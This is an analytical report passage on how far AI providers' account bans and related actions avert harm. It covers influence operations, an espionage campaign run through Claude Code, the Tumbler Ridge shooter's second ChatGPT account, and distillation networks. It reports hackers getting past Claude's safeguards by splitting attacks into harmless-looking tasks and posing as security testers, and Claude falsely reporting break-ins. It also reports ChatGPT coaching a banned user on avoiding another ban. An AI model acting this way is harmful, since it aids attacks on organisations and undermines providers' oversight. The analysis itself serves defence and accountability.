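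OpenAI rated the operation 3 in 2024 and 2 in 2025. The rating fell because OpenAI had been wrong about the earlier evidence, so the drop is not evidence that the first ban reduced the operation's reach. The 3 rested largely on "information partnerships" that the operation seemed to have with websites in Britain. VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that these were probably fictitious, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to insert material into the sites without the administrators' knowledge. With the partnerships discounted, the operation seems to have been in Category 2 all along.

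OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction. The correction also shows how unreliable a rating can be when operators benefit from appearing to have partners.

If OpenAI counts each round of bans, "Stop News" adds two to its total. The second ban may still have been worthwhile, because it cut off the operation's access to ChatGPT again, at least for a while, and the investigation revealed the operation's move to video. But the need for a second ban is also evidence that the first did not keep the operation off ChatGPT.

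A provider could report returning operators separately. Suppose it disrupts 20 operations in one year and 20 in the next, and recognises 8 of the second group as operators it banned the year before. The two years total 40 operations but only 32 operators, and at least 8 of the original 20, or 40%, came back.

OpenAI cannot always recognise a returning operator. In May 2024 it reported that Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation, had used ChatGPT. "Nine-emdash Line" resembled Spamouflage, but OpenAI found no technical link between them. An X account in "Tech and Tariffs" later posted images of the Philippine president that "Nine-emdash Line" accounts had also shared, but OpenAI considered this too little evidence to connect the two operations. These three entries in OpenAI's reports could be three separate teams or one organisation that it has disrupted three times.

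### What a low rating means

A rating reflects the reach an operation has achieved by the time investigators look at it, so a low rating may mean that the provider caught the operation early or that the operation would never have mattered. The harm averted depends on the reach the operation would have gone on to achieve, which the rating doesn't measure.

A provider might ban two Category 2 operations on the same day. One started three weeks ago and has 600 real followers, twice as many as the week before. The other has posted for two years and has 172. The first ban may have stopped an operation that was about to grow, while the second probably changed very little. The rating doesn't reflect this difference, but each operation's age and recent growth would help to show it.

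Where OpenAI's cases include dates, the operations don't seem to have been new. The Burke Institute's operators registered its website in February 2025, 18 months before OpenAI announced the bans. "Stop News" appeared in two OpenAI reports at least a year apart, and its main X account still had fewer than 200 followers. Weak operations seem to explain the low reach in these two cases better than prompt bans do, although the operators may have started using ChatGPT late, in which case OpenAI could have caught the accounts soon after they opened. Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helps propagandists make content but does not solve the problem of distributing it (Michigan Public, *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*, 2024), which is a general reason to expect weak operations.

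OpenAI took the Burke Institute seriously despite its small audience for a different reason, arguing that the operators had built a credible-looking institution they could expand over time. That is plausible, since a fake think tank with a stock of articles might become useful in a crisis or before an election. But most of the institution did not depend on ChatGPT and stayed online without it. If the institution was the danger, closing the accounts removed little of it, and the warning to journalists and to the academics named on the site probably did more good.

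The operations with high ratings are the most impressive on OpenAI's list, but they also did the most damage before the bans. "Bogus Bylines" had been placing articles for 15 months when OpenAI announced the bans, and "Dark Clark" had already drawn responses from politicians. The Daily Kos posts were still up when NPR asked about them. Low ratings are ambiguous, because a provider would publish only 1s and 2s if it caught every operation in its first week or if it caught only the incompetent ones.

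The strongest argument for the ratings is that outsiders can check them. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify its 11.4 million bans, and OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it closed in the two October 2026 cases. But VIGINUM could investigate the British websites, NBC News could count articles at the Middle East Monitor, and Philstar could find the X accounts that were still posting. Outside checks are especially important because OpenAI rates its own cases, on a scale its own investigator designed. However, OpenAI has reasons to rate a case low as well as high, since a high rating makes a ban look important but also publicizes that successful propagandists were using ChatGPT.

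However, outsiders can check only how far the material spread, not whether it changed anyone's mind. A politician's angry response may even indicate that people recognised a forgery, as with the Bolivian government's denial.

Rating an operation again several months after a ban, using the same public evidence, could test the ban's effect. OpenAI has in effect done this once, with "Stop News", and after the correction both ratings were Category 2. The audience may still have shrunk, because the categories are so broad that an operation whose views fell from 5,000 per video to 500 would remain in Category 2. Still, the first ban seems to have changed how the operators worked more than how far their material spread.

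## Two hacking campaigns cut short, one by bans and one by a warning to a software maker

A ban is most likely to prevent harm when it interrupts an attack, because some of the targets are still safe. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned hackers in the middle of an espionage campaign. Google described another case in May 2026, but it may have stopped that attack without banning anyone.

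### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs by itself, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose the targets and entered them into software they had built, which divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. The hackers stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage.

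The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most of the attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins, and The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) put the number at up to four. The group did not breach the US government, but Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that it had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by stating that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, apparently confusing the number of targets with the number of victims.

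Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, gave Congress a fuller timeline in December 2025. According to the hearing record, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. After an automated alert, staff began investigating immediately. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

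Anthropic could instead have waited until it had found all the accounts, then closed them all at once. The hackers would have had less warning but more days to break into networks.

### Harm before and after the bans

The bans came too late for the organisations that the hackers had already breached, because a ban can't recover stolen data. Guru and colleagues reported that in one intrusion, Claude packaged tens of thousands of internal records for the operators to download.

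Some of the harm probably continued after the bans. Anthropic found evidence that the hackers had passed their access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying. An intruder with a working password and a hidden account no longer needs Claude. Only the victim can shut them out, so Anthropic's warning mattered more to these organisations than its bans.

The bans could have averted harm to targets the hackers had not yet breached and to organisations they would have attacked later. The campaign lasted at most about 24 days from the first confirmed attack to the end of the investigation, and it produced up to four break-ins, or roughly one every six days. At that rate, bans that stopped the hackers for a month would have spared about five organisations, and bans that delayed them by a week would have spared about one. But the rate might have fallen if the hackers had breached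 the weakest targets first, or risen if they were getting better with practice.

The low success rate also makes it harder to guess how the campaign would have continued. SC Media calculated that the hackers had breached 10 to 17% of their targets, and said this could mean either that the targets had good defences or that the AI was not very good at the job. Claude did make mistakes that slowed the operators, such as inventing passwords and reporting break-ins that had not happened. If most of the remaining attacks had already failed when Anthropic stepped in, the bans saved few of the original 30 targets and mainly protected organisations that the hackers had not yet reached.

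How long the bans delayed the hackers depends on how quickly they could replace Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that the hardest part of the operation was building the software that directed the attacks. The hackers still had that software after the bans and could presumably have connected it to another model. Graham thought they had probably chosen Claude for its skill at coding and working independently, so a replacement might have worked less well in September 2025. But he warned that many other models could soon be able to run such an attack.

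Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers had used Claude when they could have built something private. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. If so, the bans may have deprived them of little they still wanted. But the hackers spread their work over many accounts and disguised their connections, which suggests they were trying to avoid detection.

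Even several hundred espionage accounts would have made up less than 0.1% of the accounts Anthropic banned in that half-year, however much good banning them did.

### What the report left out

Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave other defenders little they could use. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said it contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints, that organisations could search for in their systems. He added that the hackers' techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them.

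Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know which tasks the AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene, and how reliable the results were.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to give them to the general public. This is reasonable, since hackers also read threat reports and could learn what gave them away. But a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement would have had no indicators to search for.

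SC Media also noted that the report did not explain how Anthropic identified the group as Chinese, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the attribution. Graham later gave Congress some of the reasons. The operators kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays, and their targets matched known Chinese interests. The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China.

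Anthropic made at least one error of its own. It originally wrote in its summary that Claude had made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

To estimate the harm averted, outsiders would need different information from what most of the critics asked for. Anthropic's report does not give the dates of the break-ins, so readers can't tell whether any happened during the ten-day investigation. It also leaves out how many accounts the company closed, how many attacks were still in progress, whether the hackers tried to open new accounts, and what the victims did after the warning. Anthropic may not know all of this, but it could probably publish the dates and the number of accounts without helping attackers.

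### Whether the group came back

Anthropic has not reported that the group returned. The group does not appear in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. That is mildly encouraging, but a well-funded group that hides behind new accounts could have returned unrecognised or moved to another model.

The hackers may also have been waiting for a better model. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, quotes Graham as telling Congress that sophisticated actors were already preparing for the next model they could exploit. Lee thought the next attack might not involve Claude, in which case Anthropic's detection systems would not catch it.

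The bans may have stopped the group for a time, but they could not keep its method from spreading. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that every class of hacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now used the same method. Anyone can download free software that reproduces much of what the group built. Anthropic's publicity about the campaign probably wasn't the main cause of the spread, since researchers at New York University had built a similar system before the campaign became public.

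### Google's warning to a software maker

In Google's case, criminals planned to break into many organisations at once through a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the flaw was in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems through a web browser. It let someone with a valid password get past the second login check.

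Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and write the program that exploited it. The program was laid out like a textbook example, with lengthy explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not think the model was its own Gemini, so it had no reason to look for a Gemini account to close. It told the software's maker about the flaw, and the two companies worked together to disrupt the attack.

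Google claimed only that its discovery "may have prevented" the criminals from using the flaw. The company did not name the program or the criminals, so outsiders can't check how many organisations were at risk or whether the criminals attacked anyone before the maker learned of the flaw.

The harm averted could still be large. Suppose the criminals have stolen passwords for 600 organisations that use the software, and half of those organisations install a corrected version before the attack. The warning then prevents up to 300 break-ins but adds nothing to any provider's ban total. If a different provider had closed the criminals' AI account after they finished writing their attack program, its ban total would have gone up by one, and the attack could still have gone ahead.

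A fix also works against hackers who would get around a ban by switching to another model, because nobody can use the flaw against a corrected program. The criminals still have the AI that helped them find this flaw and can look for another, but they would have to find one, write a new program to exploit it and plan the attack again.

However, a fix protects only the organisations that install it. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, cited figures from Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches at the same congressional hearing. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, taking a median of 32 days. Attackers could begin exploiting known flaws on a large scale within a median of five days. The figures don't cover the program in Google's case, but they suggest that many of its users would have remained exposed for weeks.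 Other criminals can also study a published fix to work out what the flaw was and start exploiting it.

Google was able to intervene because it looks for attacks well beyond its own chatbot. Its report draws on misuse of Gemini and on its staff's investigations for hacked organisations. An AI company that monitors only its own model would have had little chance of discovering this plan.

### What investigators learn and pass on

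Google's warning did good that a count of banned accounts would not include. The same may be true of some of Anthropic's actions in the espionage case, where it shared indicators, warned victims and improved its detectors. Each of these steps could prevent later attacks, but there is much stronger evidence that Anthropic took them than that they prevented any attacks.

Graham testified that Anthropic had given technical indicators to its partners, including other leading AI developers, so that they could find similar campaigns. Neither his testimony nor Anthropic's report mentions an attack that a partner stopped as a result. There is better evidence that information from outsiders can help Anthropic find misuse of Claude. A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian operator in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to produce propaganda for a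 radio station. Anthropic removed the account, although the station could carry on without Claude.

Anthropic has since become more open with its indicators. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, reported that the September 2026 report included indicators that security teams could use, and that experts had largely applauded it. But indicators can go out of date quickly. The Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware after each detection, which would soon have made a list of file fingerprints useless. Anthropic concluded that such automation could let hackers get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them. Lee similarly objected at the time of the hearing that information sharing helps people coordinate with each other, while attacks now move at machine speed.

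Warnings to victims have a more direct effect, because victims can immediately change their passwords, delete accounts they don't recognise and fix the weakness that let the intruder in. The provider may also know things that the victim would take a long time to discover. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a hacker tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would reinfect its systems and let the hacker back in.

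In another 2026 case, Anthropic reported working with victims to deal with a threat from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment for not publishing it. The company has not published what the victims did or how much they saved. It would help to know how many organisations a provider warned and how many of them had not already noticed the intruder. Warning 20 organisations would probably shorten 15 intrusions if 15 of them had noticed nothing, but would make little difference if all 20 were already dealing with the attack.

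Anthropic also used the espionage campaign to improve its classifiers and began developing systems to detect automated attacks earlier. Guru and colleagues later studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and the company used the results to update its detectors again. The researchers found that the number of techniques a hacker used did not reliably show how dangerous the hacker was. The espionage group used 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, but received the maximum risk score because of how it had automated the whole attack. A detector that flagged only users with many techniques could have missed it.

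The public evidence doesn't show whether the new detectors catch hackers sooner. Anthropic noticed the espionage group within two weeks. In the 2026 cases, however, one attacker used a stolen API key for about three weeks, and the politically motivated hacker ran a campaign on stolen keys for a month. These are only a few notable cases, and the stolen keys helped hide the hackers, so the misuse may have lasted longer than in most cases. If Anthropic published the median time from first misuse to ban for each half-year, readers could see whether detection was getting faster.

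Even a ban after two weeks comes too late to stop an individual break-in. In the ShinyHunters cases, one attacker went from first access to stealing data in bulk within hours, and another took about three hours to get from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A ban after two weeks can protect only the organisations that the hackers would have attacked later.

The hackers Anthropic caught did not become less dangerous either. Guru and colleagues rated about 33% of the banned users as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study and 56% in the second. They acknowledged that better detection may explain part of the increase. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to analyse, and these may not represent all the hackers it banned. The increase is therefore compatible with effective enforcement, but it is not evidence that bans were discouraging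 serious hackers.

Anthropic has added safeguards to its most capable models that block requests for certain kinds of hacking as they arrive. In September 2026 it reported finding no malicious hacking on its newer Fable and Mythos models. This is encouraging, though Anthropic may have missed some, and hackers may have found the older models easier to use. But blocking a request can prevent a break-in that a ban two weeks later would come too late to stop. Blocking requests may also reduce the number of bans, if hackers give up before they have done enough for Anthropic to close their accounts.

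Outsiders depend on the companies to disclose cases like these. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that press coverage would focus on the misuse of Claude and overlook that Anthropic had found and stopped it. He expected companies to stop publishing such findings unless someone rewarded or required disclosure.

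## The Tumbler Ridge attacker, who was banned and opened a second account

OpenAI has confirmed that a person it banned in 2025 kept using ChatGPT through a second account. On 10 February 2026 that person, an 18-year-old in the small town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. Anthropic has not reported whether the hackers it banned in September 2025 came back.

### The ban and the attack

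Most of what OpenAI has disclosed about the case comes from a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, dated 26 February 2026. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's first account and that reviewers had then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

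Eight months later the attacker shot her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. The public learned of the ban within two weeks from press reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

O'Leary's letter disclosed the second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who sign up again, but it missed this account. The company found the account only after the police had named the attacker, and then shared the account with them.

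O'Leary did not say when the attacker opened the second account. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that she logged on with it soon after the ban. A later court filing makes the timing less certain. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the account had averaged about 30 messages a day from January to October 2025 and about three a day from November. Since OpenAI closed the first account in June, these averages must describe either the second account or both together. If they describe only the second, the attacker may already have had it when OpenAI banned the first.

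To find other accounts that a banned user already has open, a provider has to search for them at the time of the ban, because a check on new sign-ups can't catch them. OpenAI included this search in its April 2026 description of how it enforces its rules.

### Allegations and denials

In April 2026 the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to notify the police and for aiding and abetting the shooting. People who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. According to the September complaints, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.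 The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI gave users with deactivated accounts guidance on how to open new ones.

OpenAI denies the allegations. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part in the decision, and said public relations played no role. In the statement Bond quoted, Kwon does not dispute that investigators recommended a referral. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, employees saw the user's descriptions of gun violence as a sign of possible real violence and wanted to alert the police. Altman has apologised to the town for OpenAI's failure to alert them.

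If investigators did recommend a referral, OpenAI's detection and review both worked in June 2025, and the mistake would have been to ban the account without making the referral.

British Columbia announced its own suit in September (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). By mid-November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI had asked the federal court in California to dismiss them all. It argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's conversations and that the company had no duty to warn the police. It also argued that a psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties does not extend to it, and that the law on defective products does not apply because ChatGPT is a service.

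OpenAI also wants the case heard in British Columbia. Capriel's *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (2026) reports that the province has argued for keeping it in the United States, where the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records are. The judge is due to hear that motion on 17 December 2026. British Columbia has changed government since it sued, and CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that the departing attorney general asked the incoming premier to confirm that the suit would continue.

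### What the second account contained

OpenAI tried to keep the chat logs sealed. On 3 December 2026 the judge ordered their release, with narrow redactions for material such as tactical advice on weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Before that ruling, most of what the public knew came from Mother Jones, whose reporter had reviewed part of the chat history and spoken to three unnamed people. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

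Mother Jones reported that the attacker used the second account until the day of the shooting, and that she kept returning to the subject of violence over those eight months. She also told ChatGPT about the ban, and it advised her on how to avoid another one. If this is accurate, the ban may have made her harder to detect. It alerted her that she had broken the rules, and she used that warning to find out what would get her banned. It also separated her from her record. A reviewer who saw a violent conversation on the first account could compare it with the rest of her activity there, but the same conversation on the second account would have seemed to come from someone with no previous violations.

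This is an argument for sometimes leaving a suspicious account open and watching it, as police do with suspects. But the provider would then knowingly keep serving someone who might be planning a murder.

OpenAI's court filing gives a milder picture of the attacker's use. The lawyers pointed out that her messages dropped off from November and wrote that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The province and the school district put the full history at more than 29,000 messages, perhaps because they counted ChatGPT's replies or both accounts. Neither of OpenAI's points is very reassuring, because people can plan an attack without naming the place, and this attacker struck about three months after her use had fallen. The drop also came roughly five months after the ban, so it doesn't suggest that the ban worked.

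It is unclear whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack. People with knowledge of the case told Mother Jones that the attacker seemed to have used some tactics she had discussed with the chatbot. She might have found the same ideas elsewhere, and someone with guns and a target can carry out an attack without a chatbot's help. But the plaintiffs also claim that ChatGPT deepened her fixation on violence. If they are right, it could have made an attack much more likely even if she could have found every fact it gave her through a web search. The logs will show what ChatGPT wrote to her, but they can't establish whether she would have attacked without it.

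### A missed return leaves no record

When the attacker's account was banned in June 2025, the case would have looked like a success and added one to any tally of bans. That tally would not have changed when she used the second account or when she killed eight people.

The system for catching repeat offenders failed for up to eight months without OpenAI knowing. A provider can count only the returning users it catches. Suppose it bans 1,000 people, 300 of them return, and its software detects 200. The provider might then report a return rate of 20%, when the true rate is 30%. If the software got worse and detected only 50, the reported rate would drop to 5%, which would look like an improvement. If the provider closed each replacement account it found, the number of bans would also drop, from 1,200 to 1,050.

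OpenAI discovered its mistake because the police published a name it could search for. That almost never happens with banned users, because they usually do nothing that makes the news, so the provider has no reason to look again.

A lone person with a spare account may also be harder to recognise than a reseller running thousands of accounts, because there is much less activity to compare. The attacker could presumably have used a new email address and written about different things for a while. Checking every user's identity documents would make this harder, but would also reduce the privacy of hundreds of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

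### Why one case gives no return rate

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a person banned over violent conversations can keep using the same service through a second account. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because the public learned of the second account only as a result of the killings, and a banned user who stopped using ChatGPT would not have made the news.

Suppose that a provider bans 10,000 people in a year for violent conversations, and that one of them returns and commits a mass shooting, after which the police publish the name. The news reports would be the same whether 500 of the banned people had returned (5%) or 9,000 had (90%).

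Looking only at cases that ended in violence also makes the violence seem more predictable than it was. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours role-playing an attack on his school with ChatGPT and uploaded a map of the building and a photograph of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police about him either. As far as employees knew, he had not committed any violence by the time of the report. In the summer of 2025, his case would have looked at least as alarming as the attacker's. Anyone who learned about such users only from news of shootings would never have heard of him.

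That does not make the decision about him right. He may have been dangerous and then changed his mind, or someone else may have intervened.

In summer 2025, OpenAI staff from several departments met to discuss about ten cases and work out when to tell the police. OpenAI could check how many of those users later had other accounts and how many harmed anyone. It did not choose the cases because of what happened afterwards, but ten hard cases would be too few to give a reliable rate and would not be typical of all violence bans.

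To measure the return rate properly, the provider would need to list everyone it banned for violence in a set period, such as the first half of 2026, and follow each person for the same length of time. It would need to record whether another account shared the person's phone number, payment card or device, whether that account was opened before or after the ban, and how long it stayed open. It would also need to estimate how many people its matching missed. The provider would have to publish the rate per person rather than per account, and it would still miss anyone who had moved to a rival's chatbot.

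### Telling the police instead

When someone is planning a shooting, a referral is likely to matter more than a ban, because it informs people who can visit the person, look for weapons or arrange psychiatric care. Closing a ChatGPT account takes away one tool but doesn't affect the person's access to a gun.

It is still uncertain whether a referral to the police would have prevented this attack. The attacker had previous contacts with the police over her mental health, according to the news agency AP. A report from OpenAI might have prompted officers to act, or they might have filed it without acting.

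Referrals can also cause harm that bans mostly don't. OpenAI has said that over-enforcement could cause unintended harm, such as when the police arrive unannounced at a young person's home. If one in 1,000 people banned for violent conversations intended an attack, referring 10,000 of them would alert the police to ten potential attackers and 9,990 other people. If reviewers could narrow the group to 200 while keeping six of the ten, the police would have 194 needless cases and a chance to prevent six attacks. But if the reviewers kept none of the ten, the provider could still report 200 referrals.

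OpenAI has published one such figure: more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company previously made about 15 to 30 a year, according to a Wall Street Journal figure relayed by Mint. At 200 a quarter, it would make 800 a year, or roughly 27 to 53 times as many. Looser criteria probably explain much of the increase, though ChatGPT may also have gained users. The two figures also may not cover the same kinds of referral.

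OpenAI also said that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) noted in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how many conversations they came from.

As evidence, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. A court released the man on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

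The Brazilian case is better evidence of a useful intervention than any ban total, because the man was detained, which could have protected the child. But his detention began around 20 June, counting back 54 days, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the quarter it was reporting on. OpenAI also presumably chose these two cases because they ended well, just as journalists found Tumbler Ridge because it ended terribly, so they don't show what happened after the other referrals.

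For each referral, OpenAI could instead report whether the police contacted the person, whether they found a weapon or a plan, and whether they considered the report unfounded. The police may not tell the company this, but O'Leary promised a direct point of contact with Canadian police, which might make it easier to ask. OpenAI could also report the time between the first flag and the referral.

### What OpenAI has changed

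O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referrals, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, she said, the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, called this "cold comfort" for the families.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to help refine its criteria for police referrals "several months ago", which would be before the attack. If the looser criteria were also in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed, including the attacker's, which would have qualified according to O'Leary. She did not mention any such review. A company that changes its threshold for telling the police could report how many old bans it re-examined and how many referrals resulted.

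O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of repeat offenders, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. OpenAI has not published a figure showing whether detection has improved.

Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's receive an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence. The alert is a step between a silent ban and a call to the police, and it reaches someone who may know whether there is a gun in the house. It doesn't help when the accounts aren't linked or when the parent is the one in danger.

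On 30 October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation when a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several conversations end this way. It is also limiting what ChatGPT tells anyone about the weapons and methods of past mass attacks, and what it tells teenagers about weapons in general. A pause may have an advantage over a ban, because if the user waits and returns to the same account, OpenAI still has the earlier conversations. But if OpenAI starts pausing accounts it would once have banned, its number of bans could fall even if users behave the same way.

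British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with the attacker, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has also promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, for the second half of 2026, is due in early 2027. The reports are supposed to cover how well the safeguards work, but, as Rijo noted, OpenAI has not listed the figures they will contain or committed to publishing the number of bans.

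## Networks of replaceable accounts used to copy Claude

The Tumbler Ridge attacker had one extra account, but an organisation can have thousands. Anthropic has traced some of the largest networks of accounts to Chinese AI companies that it accuses of copying Claude through distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models this way.

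### The campaigns of early 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is roughly one request and Claude's answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Most of the requests concerned Claude's strongest skills, such as programming and operating other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and it could use the grades to reward good answers when training its own model.

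Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, shared payment methods and technical data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through proxy networks, which replace banned accounts with new ones. These networks used both Anthropic's own service and cloud platforms that offer Claude. The network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

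In a letter dated 10 June to two US senators, Anthropic blamed a larger campaign on operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen. Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic had counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

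These figures all come from Anthropic, but outsiders have measured part of the proxy trade. According to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (2026), the security firm Team Cymru found more than 80,000 servers that pass requests from users in China to American AI models. Because the provider sees only the server, it can't easily tell who the customers are. Team Cymru couldn't read the requests, so it couldn't confirm that any were for distillation. Many may have come from ordinary programmers who wanted to use Claude.

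### The dispute over distillation

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* (Eastland) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters and had no comment for Bloomberg. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Anthropic agrees that the technique is standard but objects to using it covertly, through fake accounts, on a competitor's model. Fortune (2026) placed the February accusations in a years-long debate about the line between fraud and normal industry practice.

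Anthropic itself faces lawsuits from music publishers for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use (Music Business Worldwide, *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*).

The harm from distillation is harder to identify than the harm from a scam. Anthropic loses some of its lead over competitors, which is not obviously bad for the public. Anthropic argues that the public is also at risk, because a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without Claude's safeguards. It is also uncertain how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who considered it the main reason, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

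### Why exchanges are a better unit than accounts

The February campaigns and the Alibaba campaign were almost the same size by number of accounts, at about 24,000 and 25,000. But Alibaba obtained 80% more exchanges, averaging about 1,150 per account, compared with about 670 for the other three companies together. Alibaba's exchanges averaged about 640,000 a day over the 45 days.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report contains even larger differences. The figures for Zhipu and Moonshot below come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the last column is calculated from the published numbers.

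| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | almost 25,000 | over 28.8 million | about 1,150 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | about 2,820 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | about 300,000 | about 56 |

If Anthropic had banned all the accounts in the last two rows, it would have recorded nearly 20 times as many bans for Moonshot as for Zhipu, even though Zhipu had obtained more than twice as many exchanges. Someone who judged enforcement by the number of accounts banned would have wrongly prioritized Moonshot's network.

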